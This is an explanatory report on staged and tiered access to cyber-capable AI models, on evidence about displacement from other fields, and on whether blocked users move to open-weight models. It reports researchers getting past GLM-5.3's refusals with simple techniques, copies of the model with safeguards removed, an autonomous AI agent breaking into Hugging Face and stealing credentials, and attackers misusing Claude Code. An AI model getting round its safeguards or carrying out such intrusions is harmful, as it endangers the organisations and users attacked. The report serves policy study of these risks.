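A company can also delay public access through a staged release, giving a new model to a small group first and to others later or not at all. The hope is that defenders will use the model to repair their systems, so that attackers find less to exploit when they get something similar. Unlike a waiting period for guns, the delay isn't meant to make attackers lose interest.

Anthropic gave organisations access in stages to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software, work out how to exploit them and sometimes chain several together. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June it added about 150 more, which had to meet its security criteria. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that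 the newcomers came from more than 15 countries and from sectors with few earlier members, such as energy, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on one of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people.

By the time of the expansion, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) gives a separate figure of more than 23,000 flaws of all kinds, over a quarter of which the model rated as serious. Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of those and agreed with the model on 90.6% of them.

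Giving some organisations access helped others only if those with access could share what they found. At first Anthropic required partners to keep findings inside the programme. It later let them tell regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they disclosed flaws responsibly. Large American banks used the model and passed what they learned to smaller banks that had no access.

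Restricting access to a small group also has a weakness. Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that the organisations cleared to use such tools become valuable targets. An attacker who broke into one might gain access to the model or to a list of unrepaired flaws.

In June, Anthropic expected rivals to reach a similar level within six to twelve months, with no guarantee of equivalent safeguards, so it treated the head start as temporary from the beginning. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* reports that by October the company had merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program into the three levels of access it now offers. This turned a staged release into permanent tiered access.

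### What a head start is worth if patches are slow

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has tracked findings and fixes in the ledger that Anthropic publishes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings in September, of which 202 had a fix. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reported 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by November, an increase of almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months.

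These totals make repairs look slower than they are, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone who could act on them. In September, it had told maintainers about only 2,096 of the flaws still open. Including the 202 already repaired, about 9% of the flaws that maintainers knew about had been fixed, against less than 1% of all findings. That rate is still low, but part of the delay came from the time Anthropic needed to check and report its findings.

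In October, Anthropic tried to shorten that step. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends the model's reports, without human review, to open-source projects that opt in. This gets reports out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers, many of whom have little time. VulnCheck found that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not real vulnerabilities.

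A later count was somewhat better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or about 12%. These figures don't fully match VulnCheck's, probably because the two count different things. By comparison, Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where its own engineers could make the repairs.

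So a head start is probably worth much more to the organisations that have the model than to everyone who relies on shared software. Public counts would miss most of the benefit to those organisations, because a bank has no reason to announce each flaw it repairs in its own systems. Public counts also treat all flaws alike, although the 12% that have patches may include a larger share of the dangerous ones. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws in the public CVE catalogue that it could trace to Anthropic. The head start could be working, or attackers could have plenty of easier ways to break in.

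If a model with similar abilities became available to everyone today, the head start would have delayed the danger from the 88% of open-source flaws without a confirmed patch, but not removed it. A longer delay would help only if repairs continued, and at VulnCheck's rate of 15 fixes in two months, they nearly stopped. Money and staff for maintainers might therefore add more safety than another month of restricted access.

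This problem is harder for makers of open-weight models, because they can't lengthen the delay once they release the files. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company held back its files for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and set up a tiered programme for selected security partners. Z.ai was already selling access to the model through its service, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, so the delay mainly kept people from running and altering it on their own machines.

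Safeguards that Z.ai improved in those two weeks would mainly protect its own service, because the company acknowledged, Axios reports, that it would lose control of the model once the files were public. Repairs that defenders made in the meantime could last. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Two weeks is very little time to repair them. By comparison, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027.

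## When other fields added friction, did people stop or go elsewhere?

Criminologists call it displacement when a delay or an identity check sends people elsewhere for the same thing. AI companies can't observe it, so the earlier example of net harm used invented numbers. Researchers in public health, drug policy and policing can often measure it, because their counts of deaths, arrests or website visits include the people who switched.

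Ordinary crime usually doesn't seem to move elsewhere when it is made harder to commit. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that did this for a particular crime in a particular setting, for example with better locks or lighting. Crime appeared to have moved in 26% of the 574 observations that could show whether it had, and the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected place. In 27%, crime also fell in places the project hadn't protected, perhaps because offenders didn't know exactly where the protection ended.

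These percentages are only a general guide, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Two reviewers judged whether each observation was consistent with displacement or its opposite. Evaluators who check only neighbouring streets will also miss a burglar who has moved to another town, although displacement was still uncommon in the studies of larger areas that *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers. The bigger problem with the comparison to burglary is that someone turned away by a website can open another in seconds, while a burglar has to find another house.

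### When British gas became safer

In the early 1960s, poisoning by domestic gas accounted for about 43% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers made the gas from coal, so it contained a lot of carbon monoxide, but from the late 1950s they gradually switched to gas that contained much less. The switch removed a means of suicide from millions of homes, and anyone who looked for another had to make more effort. This wasn't deliberate friction, since nobody had to apply or wait.

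*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) compared suicide rates with the carbon monoxide content of the gas from 1960 to 1971. Gas suicides fell as the carbon monoxide content fell, for both sexes and at every age. Kreitman concluded that the safer gas was the likely cause, and that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced such a change. Suicides by other methods generally rose, sharply in some groups.

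The number of lives saved depends on how much of the rise in other methods came from people who would otherwise have used gas. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. In England and Wales, gas suicides fell by 8.65 per 100,000 people between 1962–63 and 1970–71 (from 10.4 to 1.75), while all suicides fell by 8.00 (from 24.15 to 16.15), so the rise in other methods offset only about 8% of the drop in gas suicides. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 4.00 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, but all suicides fell by only 0.94, so other methods offset about three quarters of the drop.

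Some of those other suicides would have happened anyway. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million between 1962 and 1973, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, they would explain only two fifths of that rise. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* found that suicides by other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries where the comparison was possible, fell in two and stayed level in three. Lim and colleagues think that these changes followed long-running trends and had little to do with the gas, which seems right for the Netherlands but is harder to tell for Scotland.

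Many people probably didn't switch methods because the crisis passed first, which is also why gun waiting periods prevent some suicides. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that people often prefer one particular method, and that those who do switch are more likely to survive if the new method is less deadly.

### Smaller packs and pesticide licences

In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. It also limited aspirin packs so that people wouldn't switch to aspirin. The rule added very little effort, because someone could still buy another pack in the next shop.

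Lim and colleagues report that paracetamol suicides in England and Wales had fallen 43% by 2009, with no significant change in suicides by other methods. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall the limit on pack sizes caused. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) reports that deaths averaged 212 a year in the six years before the limit and 154 in the six years after. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan and colleagues, 2007) compared the fall with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the limit was responsible. If fatal poisonings were falling in general, paracetamol deaths would have dropped without it. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* adds that Scotland, which had the same limit, did not see the same benefits.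 The limit seems likely to have had some effect, but the 43% figure may overstate it.

Several countries also tried a form of vetted access, selling a very poisonous pesticide only to people with an occupational licence instead of banning it. Finland did this with parathion in 1960, and suicides by parathion fell from 1.71 to 0.32 per 100,000 by 1973. Britain did it with concentrated paraquat in 1972, and paraquat suicides rose from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland began licensing paraquat sales in 1975, and cases rose from 7 the year before to 13 the year after.

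The numbers are small, and Lim and colleagues don't explain the difference between the countries. One possibility is that a licence controls only the sale, so other members of the household can still reach the container once it is in the shed. Similarly, someone other than the verified user can gain access to an AI account.

Outright bans have a better record. Sri Lanka banned three pesticides between 2008 and 2011. Between 2011 and 2015, the pesticide suicide rate fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and the overall suicide rate fell by almost as much, from 18.3 to 14.3.

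### Methamphetamine: a shortage that lasted months

Methamphetamine producers need ephedrine or a close chemical relative, which only large industrial plants can make. In mid-1995 the American government cut off much of the illegal supply. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked the effects in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions to drug treatment fell by 35%, and use among people who had been arrested fell by 55%.

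The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to theirs within eighteen. If admissions rose back at a steady rate over those eighteen months, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of them. That is a real benefit, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in violent or property crime, even while the drug was scarce.

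Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the initial success to the small number of suppliers of the ingredient, according to a passage quoted in *It’s hard to change a market*, and warned that that success might be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin. In *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, Pollack blames the recovery on the many ways suppliers could find new manufacturing processes.

As these controls expanded, producers moved after each new law to whatever remained unregulated. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, describe a 1988 federal law that covered the ingredients as bulk powder but not as tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets, and laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on larger sales but exempted blister packs. By the early 2000s, many producers were buying ordinary cold medicine.

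Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states responded with rules that resemble the checks AI companies now use. Shops had to keep the medicine out of customers' reach and limit how much each person could buy. Most states also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook to stop people from getting around the limit with repeated purchases.

Dobkin and colleagues compared states before and after each state's rules took effect and found that the number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so production within the United States fell by only about 25%. They also found no change in the price of the drug, in the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive, or in arrests. Imports from Mexico rose at around the same time, which probably explains why users were barely affected.

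The rules still did some good, because home laboratories are dangerous and leave toxic waste, but they also inconvenienced people with colds. Stricter rules that required a prescription had much the same result. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories but no effect on price.

Friction can also change who supplies a drug. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes this shift in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated. Controls on the ingredients did not clearly reduce poisonings, and organised crime took on a larger role. Amateurs are the easiest to deter, and the professionals who replace them may be harder to stop.

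### OxyContin: good screening, bad outcome

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills it sent to pharmacies with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve.

The change to OxyContin was close to ideal as a screen. Patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same relief as before, so almost the entire burden fell on people who misused it. The change also met its immediate goal, as misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%.

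Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, studied what those people did instead. Purdue changed the pill everywhere at once, so the paper compares states with high and low rates of earlier misuse, since the change should have mattered most where misuse was common. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in both groups of states. Starting the year after the change, they rose fastest where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the change led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Nationally, heroin deaths roughly tripled between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may account for as much as 80% of the increase.

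Total overdose deaths did not change, because additional heroin deaths roughly offset any reduction in deaths from pills. Research published by the Cato Institute also found that heroin deaths replaced other opioid deaths one for one.

Other researchers have argued that heroin use was already rising before 2010, so the new pill can't be the main cause. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had crept up since 2007 but point to the sharp break in 2010. To check whether other policies could explain the pattern, they excluded Florida, which was closing clinics that prescribed opioids freely, and the result held. Across states, OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. The 80% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it extrapolates from differences between states to the whole country.

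In a small survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third responded to the new pill by switching to other drugs, and 70% of those chose heroin. Only 3% stopped using drugs altogether. Under the earlier condition for net harm, if there were no monitoring, the new pill would reduce harm only if the substitute were less than about 1.09 times as harmful as the original (1 + 3/33). Heroin is surely more than 9% more dangerous than a prescription pill of known strength, so even a near-perfect screen could not make up for the harm from switching.

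Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulated pill led illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. People who switched to those markets added to their growth, an effect that a comparison made soon after the change would have missed.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Starting with Louisiana in January 2023, about half of American states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults, usually with a government ID or a commercial age-checking service. Of these cases, this is the most similar to an identity check on an AI model, because the product and its rivals are both online.

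Pornhub complied with the age-verification law in Louisiana, where the check revealed only that a visitor was over 18, and blocked visitors from nearly every other state that passed such a law. XVideos, whose owner is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in states with age-verification laws with a synthetic control, a combination of states without such laws whose searches had followed the same path beforehand. They published their plan before running the analysis, then repeated it with many other reasonable choices to check that the results held. In the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than in the synthetic control, searches for XVideos were 48% higher, and searches for VPNs (virtual private networks)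 were 24% higher. A VPN can make someone in Texas appear to be in a state without the law. The Phoenix Center describes another study of Google searches, in which VPN searches rose 47% in the first week and stayed higher for about 20 weeks.

The pattern in Louisiana was largely the same as elsewhere, even though Pornhub stayed open there and its age check was unusually private. A light check can apparently drive away many users when they can easily switch to another site.

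Search data can't show how many people switched. Google scores each term against its own busiest week, so a 51% fall for one term and a 48% rise for another may represent very different numbers of searches. The data also doesn't include searchers' ages, although the laws were meant for children.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, got closer to an answer with the browsing records of about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to tracking. The records tie each device to its owner's home, so a VPN doesn't hide where the person lives. Brown and colleagues compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it hadn't yet, or never did. Out of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites,

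- 50 were on sites that never applied any restriction, and stayed there
- 30 continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones
- 10 stopped.

So the laws ended about a fifth of the time people had spent on the sites that complied. Time spent on Pornhub fell 54%, and that figure alone would make the laws look far more effective than they were.

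The results have several weaknesses. Brown and colleagues infer VPN use from visits that the blocks should have prevented. They can't see private browsing, most of the devices are desktop computers, and they follow each state for only about two months after its block. The panel contains no children's devices, and the indirect evidence about children conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers would also get around the blocks. But time spent on adult sites fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without.

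Pornhub mostly blocked whole states, so these figures also describe people who were refused access more than people who could have shown an ID and continued. Fewer might have needed a VPN if they had been offered a working ID check.

### What separates the cases

Whether people stopped or went elsewhere seems to depend mostly on how close the substitute is, how strong and lasting the motive is, and how much effort the switch takes.

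| Case | Nearest substitute | Motive | Effort to switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gas, England and Wales | Other methods | Intense, often brief | Some planning | Suicides fell by a third |
| Smaller paracetamol packs | Another pack | Often brief | A second shop | Fewer deaths, cause disputed |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Other ingredients | Addiction and profit | Months for suppliers | Mostly back within 18 months |
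| Cold medicine rules | Imported drug | Addiction and profit | Little for users | Fewer laboratories, same use |
| New OxyContin pill | Heroin | Addiction | Finding a dealer | No change in overdose deaths |
| Age checks | Other sites, VPNs | Mild | Seconds or minutes | About 10% of use stopped |

The choice rule compared a gated service with a person's best alternative, a. Suppose the substitute gives a share q of the original's value v, and switching costs s in effort. Then a is q × v − s, or zero if that comes out negative, and someone who has been turned away gives up when

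s > q × v.

Suppose a substitute is 90% as good as the original, and switching is worth the effort only if the substitute is worth more than 20 to the person. Someone who valued the original at 20 would value the substitute at 18 and stop. Someone who valued the original at 200 would value the substitute at 180 and readily switch. Whether the obstacle stops someone therefore depends on how strongly they are motivated, even when the substitute is the same.

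How long a motive lasts matters because a strong wish can fade before the person manages to switch, as with gun waiting periods. This would explain how small packs could save lives even though people can buy the same thing at a nearby shop. OxyContin users had motives at least as strong as those of many people in the gas study, but they were still addicted the following week.

Weak motivation does little to keep people from going elsewhere when switching takes almost no effort. Few people would have gone to great lengths to visit one pornography site over another, but changing sites was easy. Switching can also get easier over time, as it did for methamphetamine once suppliers adapted, so a company that measured displacement a month after adding a check might get a different result a year later.

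Six cases are too few to properly test three conditions, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. The conditions also overlap, since a substitute that takes great effort to reach is in practice not a close one. Considering them is still more useful than asking whether friction "works", because someone can estimate each one for a new case before adding friction.

### A rare, planned catastrophe is different

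Most of these studies deal with acts that thousands of people commit, and a policy that reduces them by a third is a great success. A safeguard against catastrophe has to be judged by whether even one person succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 people are idly curious about making a biological weapon and each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding, while five are serious planners with a 2% chance each. An obstacle that deters everyone except the serious planners would stop 95% of the people but reduce the expected number of attacks by only about 9%.

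The gas and paracetamol findings largely concern people in short-lived crises, and someone who plans an attack for months isn't in one. Controls on the ingredients of explosives are a closer comparison because they also have to work against people who plan ahead.

Nobody could do a similar study of a catastrophe either. Alpert and colleagues could detect a change in heroin deaths because more than 10,000 Americans died from heroin in 2014 alone. If a company added a check to prevent a kind of attack that has never happened, it would see no attacks before or after, whether the check had stopped somebody, sent them elsewhere or made no difference.

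Methamphetamine suppliers looked for new ingredients because they had many paying customers. A lone attacker doesn't create that kind of market, which favours friction as a safeguard for AI. However, AI developers release capable models for ordinary commercial reasons, so an attacker may find a substitute even without demand from misusers.

A slightly worse substitute may also hinder a complicated project much more than a drug habit. If an attack had ten difficult steps and the guarded model gave someone a 90% chance of completing each, the whole attack would succeed about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Switching to a substitute that gave an 80% chance at each step would cut that to about 11% (0.8¹⁰), preventing more than two thirds of the successes. The gap would be narrower if the attacker could notice and retry failed steps.

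## When AI companies add friction, do users move to unguarded models?

The ten-step example assumed that an attacker who lost access to a guarded model could find a slightly worse one. That substitute would often be an open-weight model, which anyone can run without its maker knowing. Government institutes have measured how well these models can break into computer systems. There is much less evidence about who switches to them, and most of it comes from individual incidents.

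### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is the time it takes open-weight models to match the capability of closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures it by giving both kinds of model the same tests and counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches its results. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

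AISI gives a range partly because it uses two types of test. Each narrow task tests one skill, such as exploiting a flaw, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking a cipher. The July comparison used 70 narrow tasks, from problems that suit a data analyst with little security experience to eight that usually require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

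The other type of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish on its own. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

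A cyber range is closer to a real break-in, which requires many steps in the right order. But AISI treats range results as weaker evidence, because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. An attacker could partly make up for poor planning by writing better software around the model, so the seven-month figure may be too reassuring. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

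The lag also depends on which open-weight model AISI tests. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. But someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the strongest open-weight one available, so V4-Pro's longer lag gives defenders no extra time.

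American government testers reached a similar estimate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, combines the results of several benchmarks into one score for each model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and that its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

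GLM-5.2 was still far behind the strongest closed models of its time. CAISI used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful exploit it can, and scores points for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

### Two newer models

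In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the same month, did not match it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It did not gain full control of the target for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, whereas the best models did so for about 20.

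GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai released its files at the end of August, after a two-week delay. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag was less than five months. In June, Anthropic had expected rivals to need another six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3 took less than three.

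Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of the improvement to further training. According to Axios, that training included hacking tasks in controlled environments. Two months of extra training therefore closed much of the gap without the expense of a new base model.

Other results are less dramatic. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at building exploits. This is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was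 the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but it was behind the leading closed ones.

Some of these testers have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and a finding that a rival's release was dangerous also supports Anthropic's policy of restricting access. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI and could gain from either understating Chinese progress or exaggerating the danger, so it is hard to tell which way any bias would run. CAISI did report some results in Z.ai's favour, for example that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than the other open-weight models it tested.

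The broad picture doesn't depend on either of them. AISI has no model to sell, and its four-month figure for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks matches CAISI's. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The claim that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview rests most heavily on Anthropic's word, although the French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that CAISI's own tests had the same result.

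### Lower prices and fewer refusals

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI compared the makers' advertised prices for each open-weight model and a closed model of similar ability.

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on a range | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |
| One narrow task | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The narrow-task costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so GLM-5.2 should be compared with Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5.

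A low price can make up for poor reliability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, someone who ran it 22 times would have about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²²). The true rate could be quite different, since the estimate rests on a single success. Twenty failed attempts would probably attract attention in a real network, but AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

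Cheap retries help an attacker more when they can practise in private. Someone building an exploit for Chrome can test it on their own copy of the browser as often as they like. Le Fil IA reports that, in Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

The ability scores also understate how attractive open-weight models are to people who have been blocked. CAISI measured the closed models' ability with their outer safeguards off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. If Opus 4.8 refuses to help someone build an exploit, its effective score for that person is zero, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

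GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. In CAISI's tests, it refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, and a set of publicly known jailbreaks did little to change that. But it never refused the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without mentioning harm. It would help the hospital's tester, and it would also help a criminal who copied the tester's wording.

Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference matters less than it seems to, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. Le Fil IA reports that versions of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards were already circulating online in September. CAISI therefore treats its own refusal tests as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

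### The lag in biology

AISI measured only hacking ability and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else, so the 4-to-7-month figure can't be applied to biology. CAISI's estimate of a six-month lag in overall ability includes science benchmarks, but these are closer to exams than to laboratory work. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on one set of graduate-level questions, and the three American models in the comparison scored between 91% and 96%. All four scores are too close to the maximum to show how far apart the models are.

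The lag may be longer in biology because results are harder to check automatically. A computer can test at once whether an exploit works, so a company can let its model practise thousands of times. It is much harder to automate a check of whether advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a misuser biological abilities unavailable elsewhere, which also implies that open-weight models had not caught up by the summer of 2026, though Anthropic was assessing its own product.

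CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, although it refused more often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer could waste weeks of a novice's time, so the results show how readily the model answers but not how much its answers would help.

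### An honest user who switched

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done.

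Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Under the choice rule, a block reduces the service's value for that task to zero, so users switch to any adequate alternative. Vetted access might have kept Hugging Face on the hosted models, because it is meant for uses such as responding to break-ins. But applying during the attack would have taken too long. Graham Helton's approval took a few days, and Hugging Face had only hours.

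Running GLM-5.2 also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside Hugging Face's own systems. That benefit would remain even if the providers relaxed their safeguards, so a user who leaves because of friction may have other reasons not to come back. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves, so the block may have changed the plans of many organisations that never encountered it.

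Hugging Face does not regard its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and said it was passing the feedback on to the providers. The company has some commercial interest in the disclosure, because its business depends on people using open models. When it published the account, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or bypassed a hosted model's safeguards.

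The case also doesn't show that smaller defenders could do the same. One reader asked in the comments whether a firm without expensive servers could analyse such an attack, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines. Even so, the firm would need someone who could set them up in the middle of a crisis. Friction on hosted models might leave many honest users doing the work by hand.

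News reports in 2026 also described security researchers leaving American models because of their restrictions. These reports are weaker evidence than Hugging Face's account, since a researcher who complains about a model in public may keep paying for it. Someone can also use a closed model for most work and an open-weight one for the tasks the closed one refuses.

### Why some attackers stay on monitored services

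Attackers continue to use Claude, even though criminals would seem to have the best reason to choose an unmonitored model. In 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, and a Chinese state-backed group that had used it against about 30 targets. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who used a stolen API key in 2026 also chose Claude.

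Several things could explain this.

- Closed models are better, and a misuser who expects to get past the safeguards has little reason to accept a weaker tool.
- Running a large open-weight model takes either specialised chips or a company willing to rent them out, and a subscription takes minutes to set up.
- The misuser may not be paying. Someone with a stolen key uses the best model at the owner's expense.
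- A ban costs little if the misuser can quickly get another account.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) adds that many attackers have more ambition than skill. They may be slow to adopt a model they have to install and adapt themselves.

But reports from AI companies are a biased sample. Anthropic can see only the attackers who stay on Claude, so its reports would describe attackers who stayed even if most had left. Investigators who examine the victims' systems don't have this limitation, because they may find traces of whatever the attacker used.

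After intrusions at South Korean banks in 2026, the security company CrowdStrike found that the attackers had used an open-source tool alongside Claude Code. The case suggests that misusers don't have to choose between staying with a guarded model and leaving it. They can do most of a project with the stronger model and use an unguarded tool for the parts that the model refuses. However, one set of attacks can't show what most attackers do, and the open-source tool wasn't necessarily an open-weight model.

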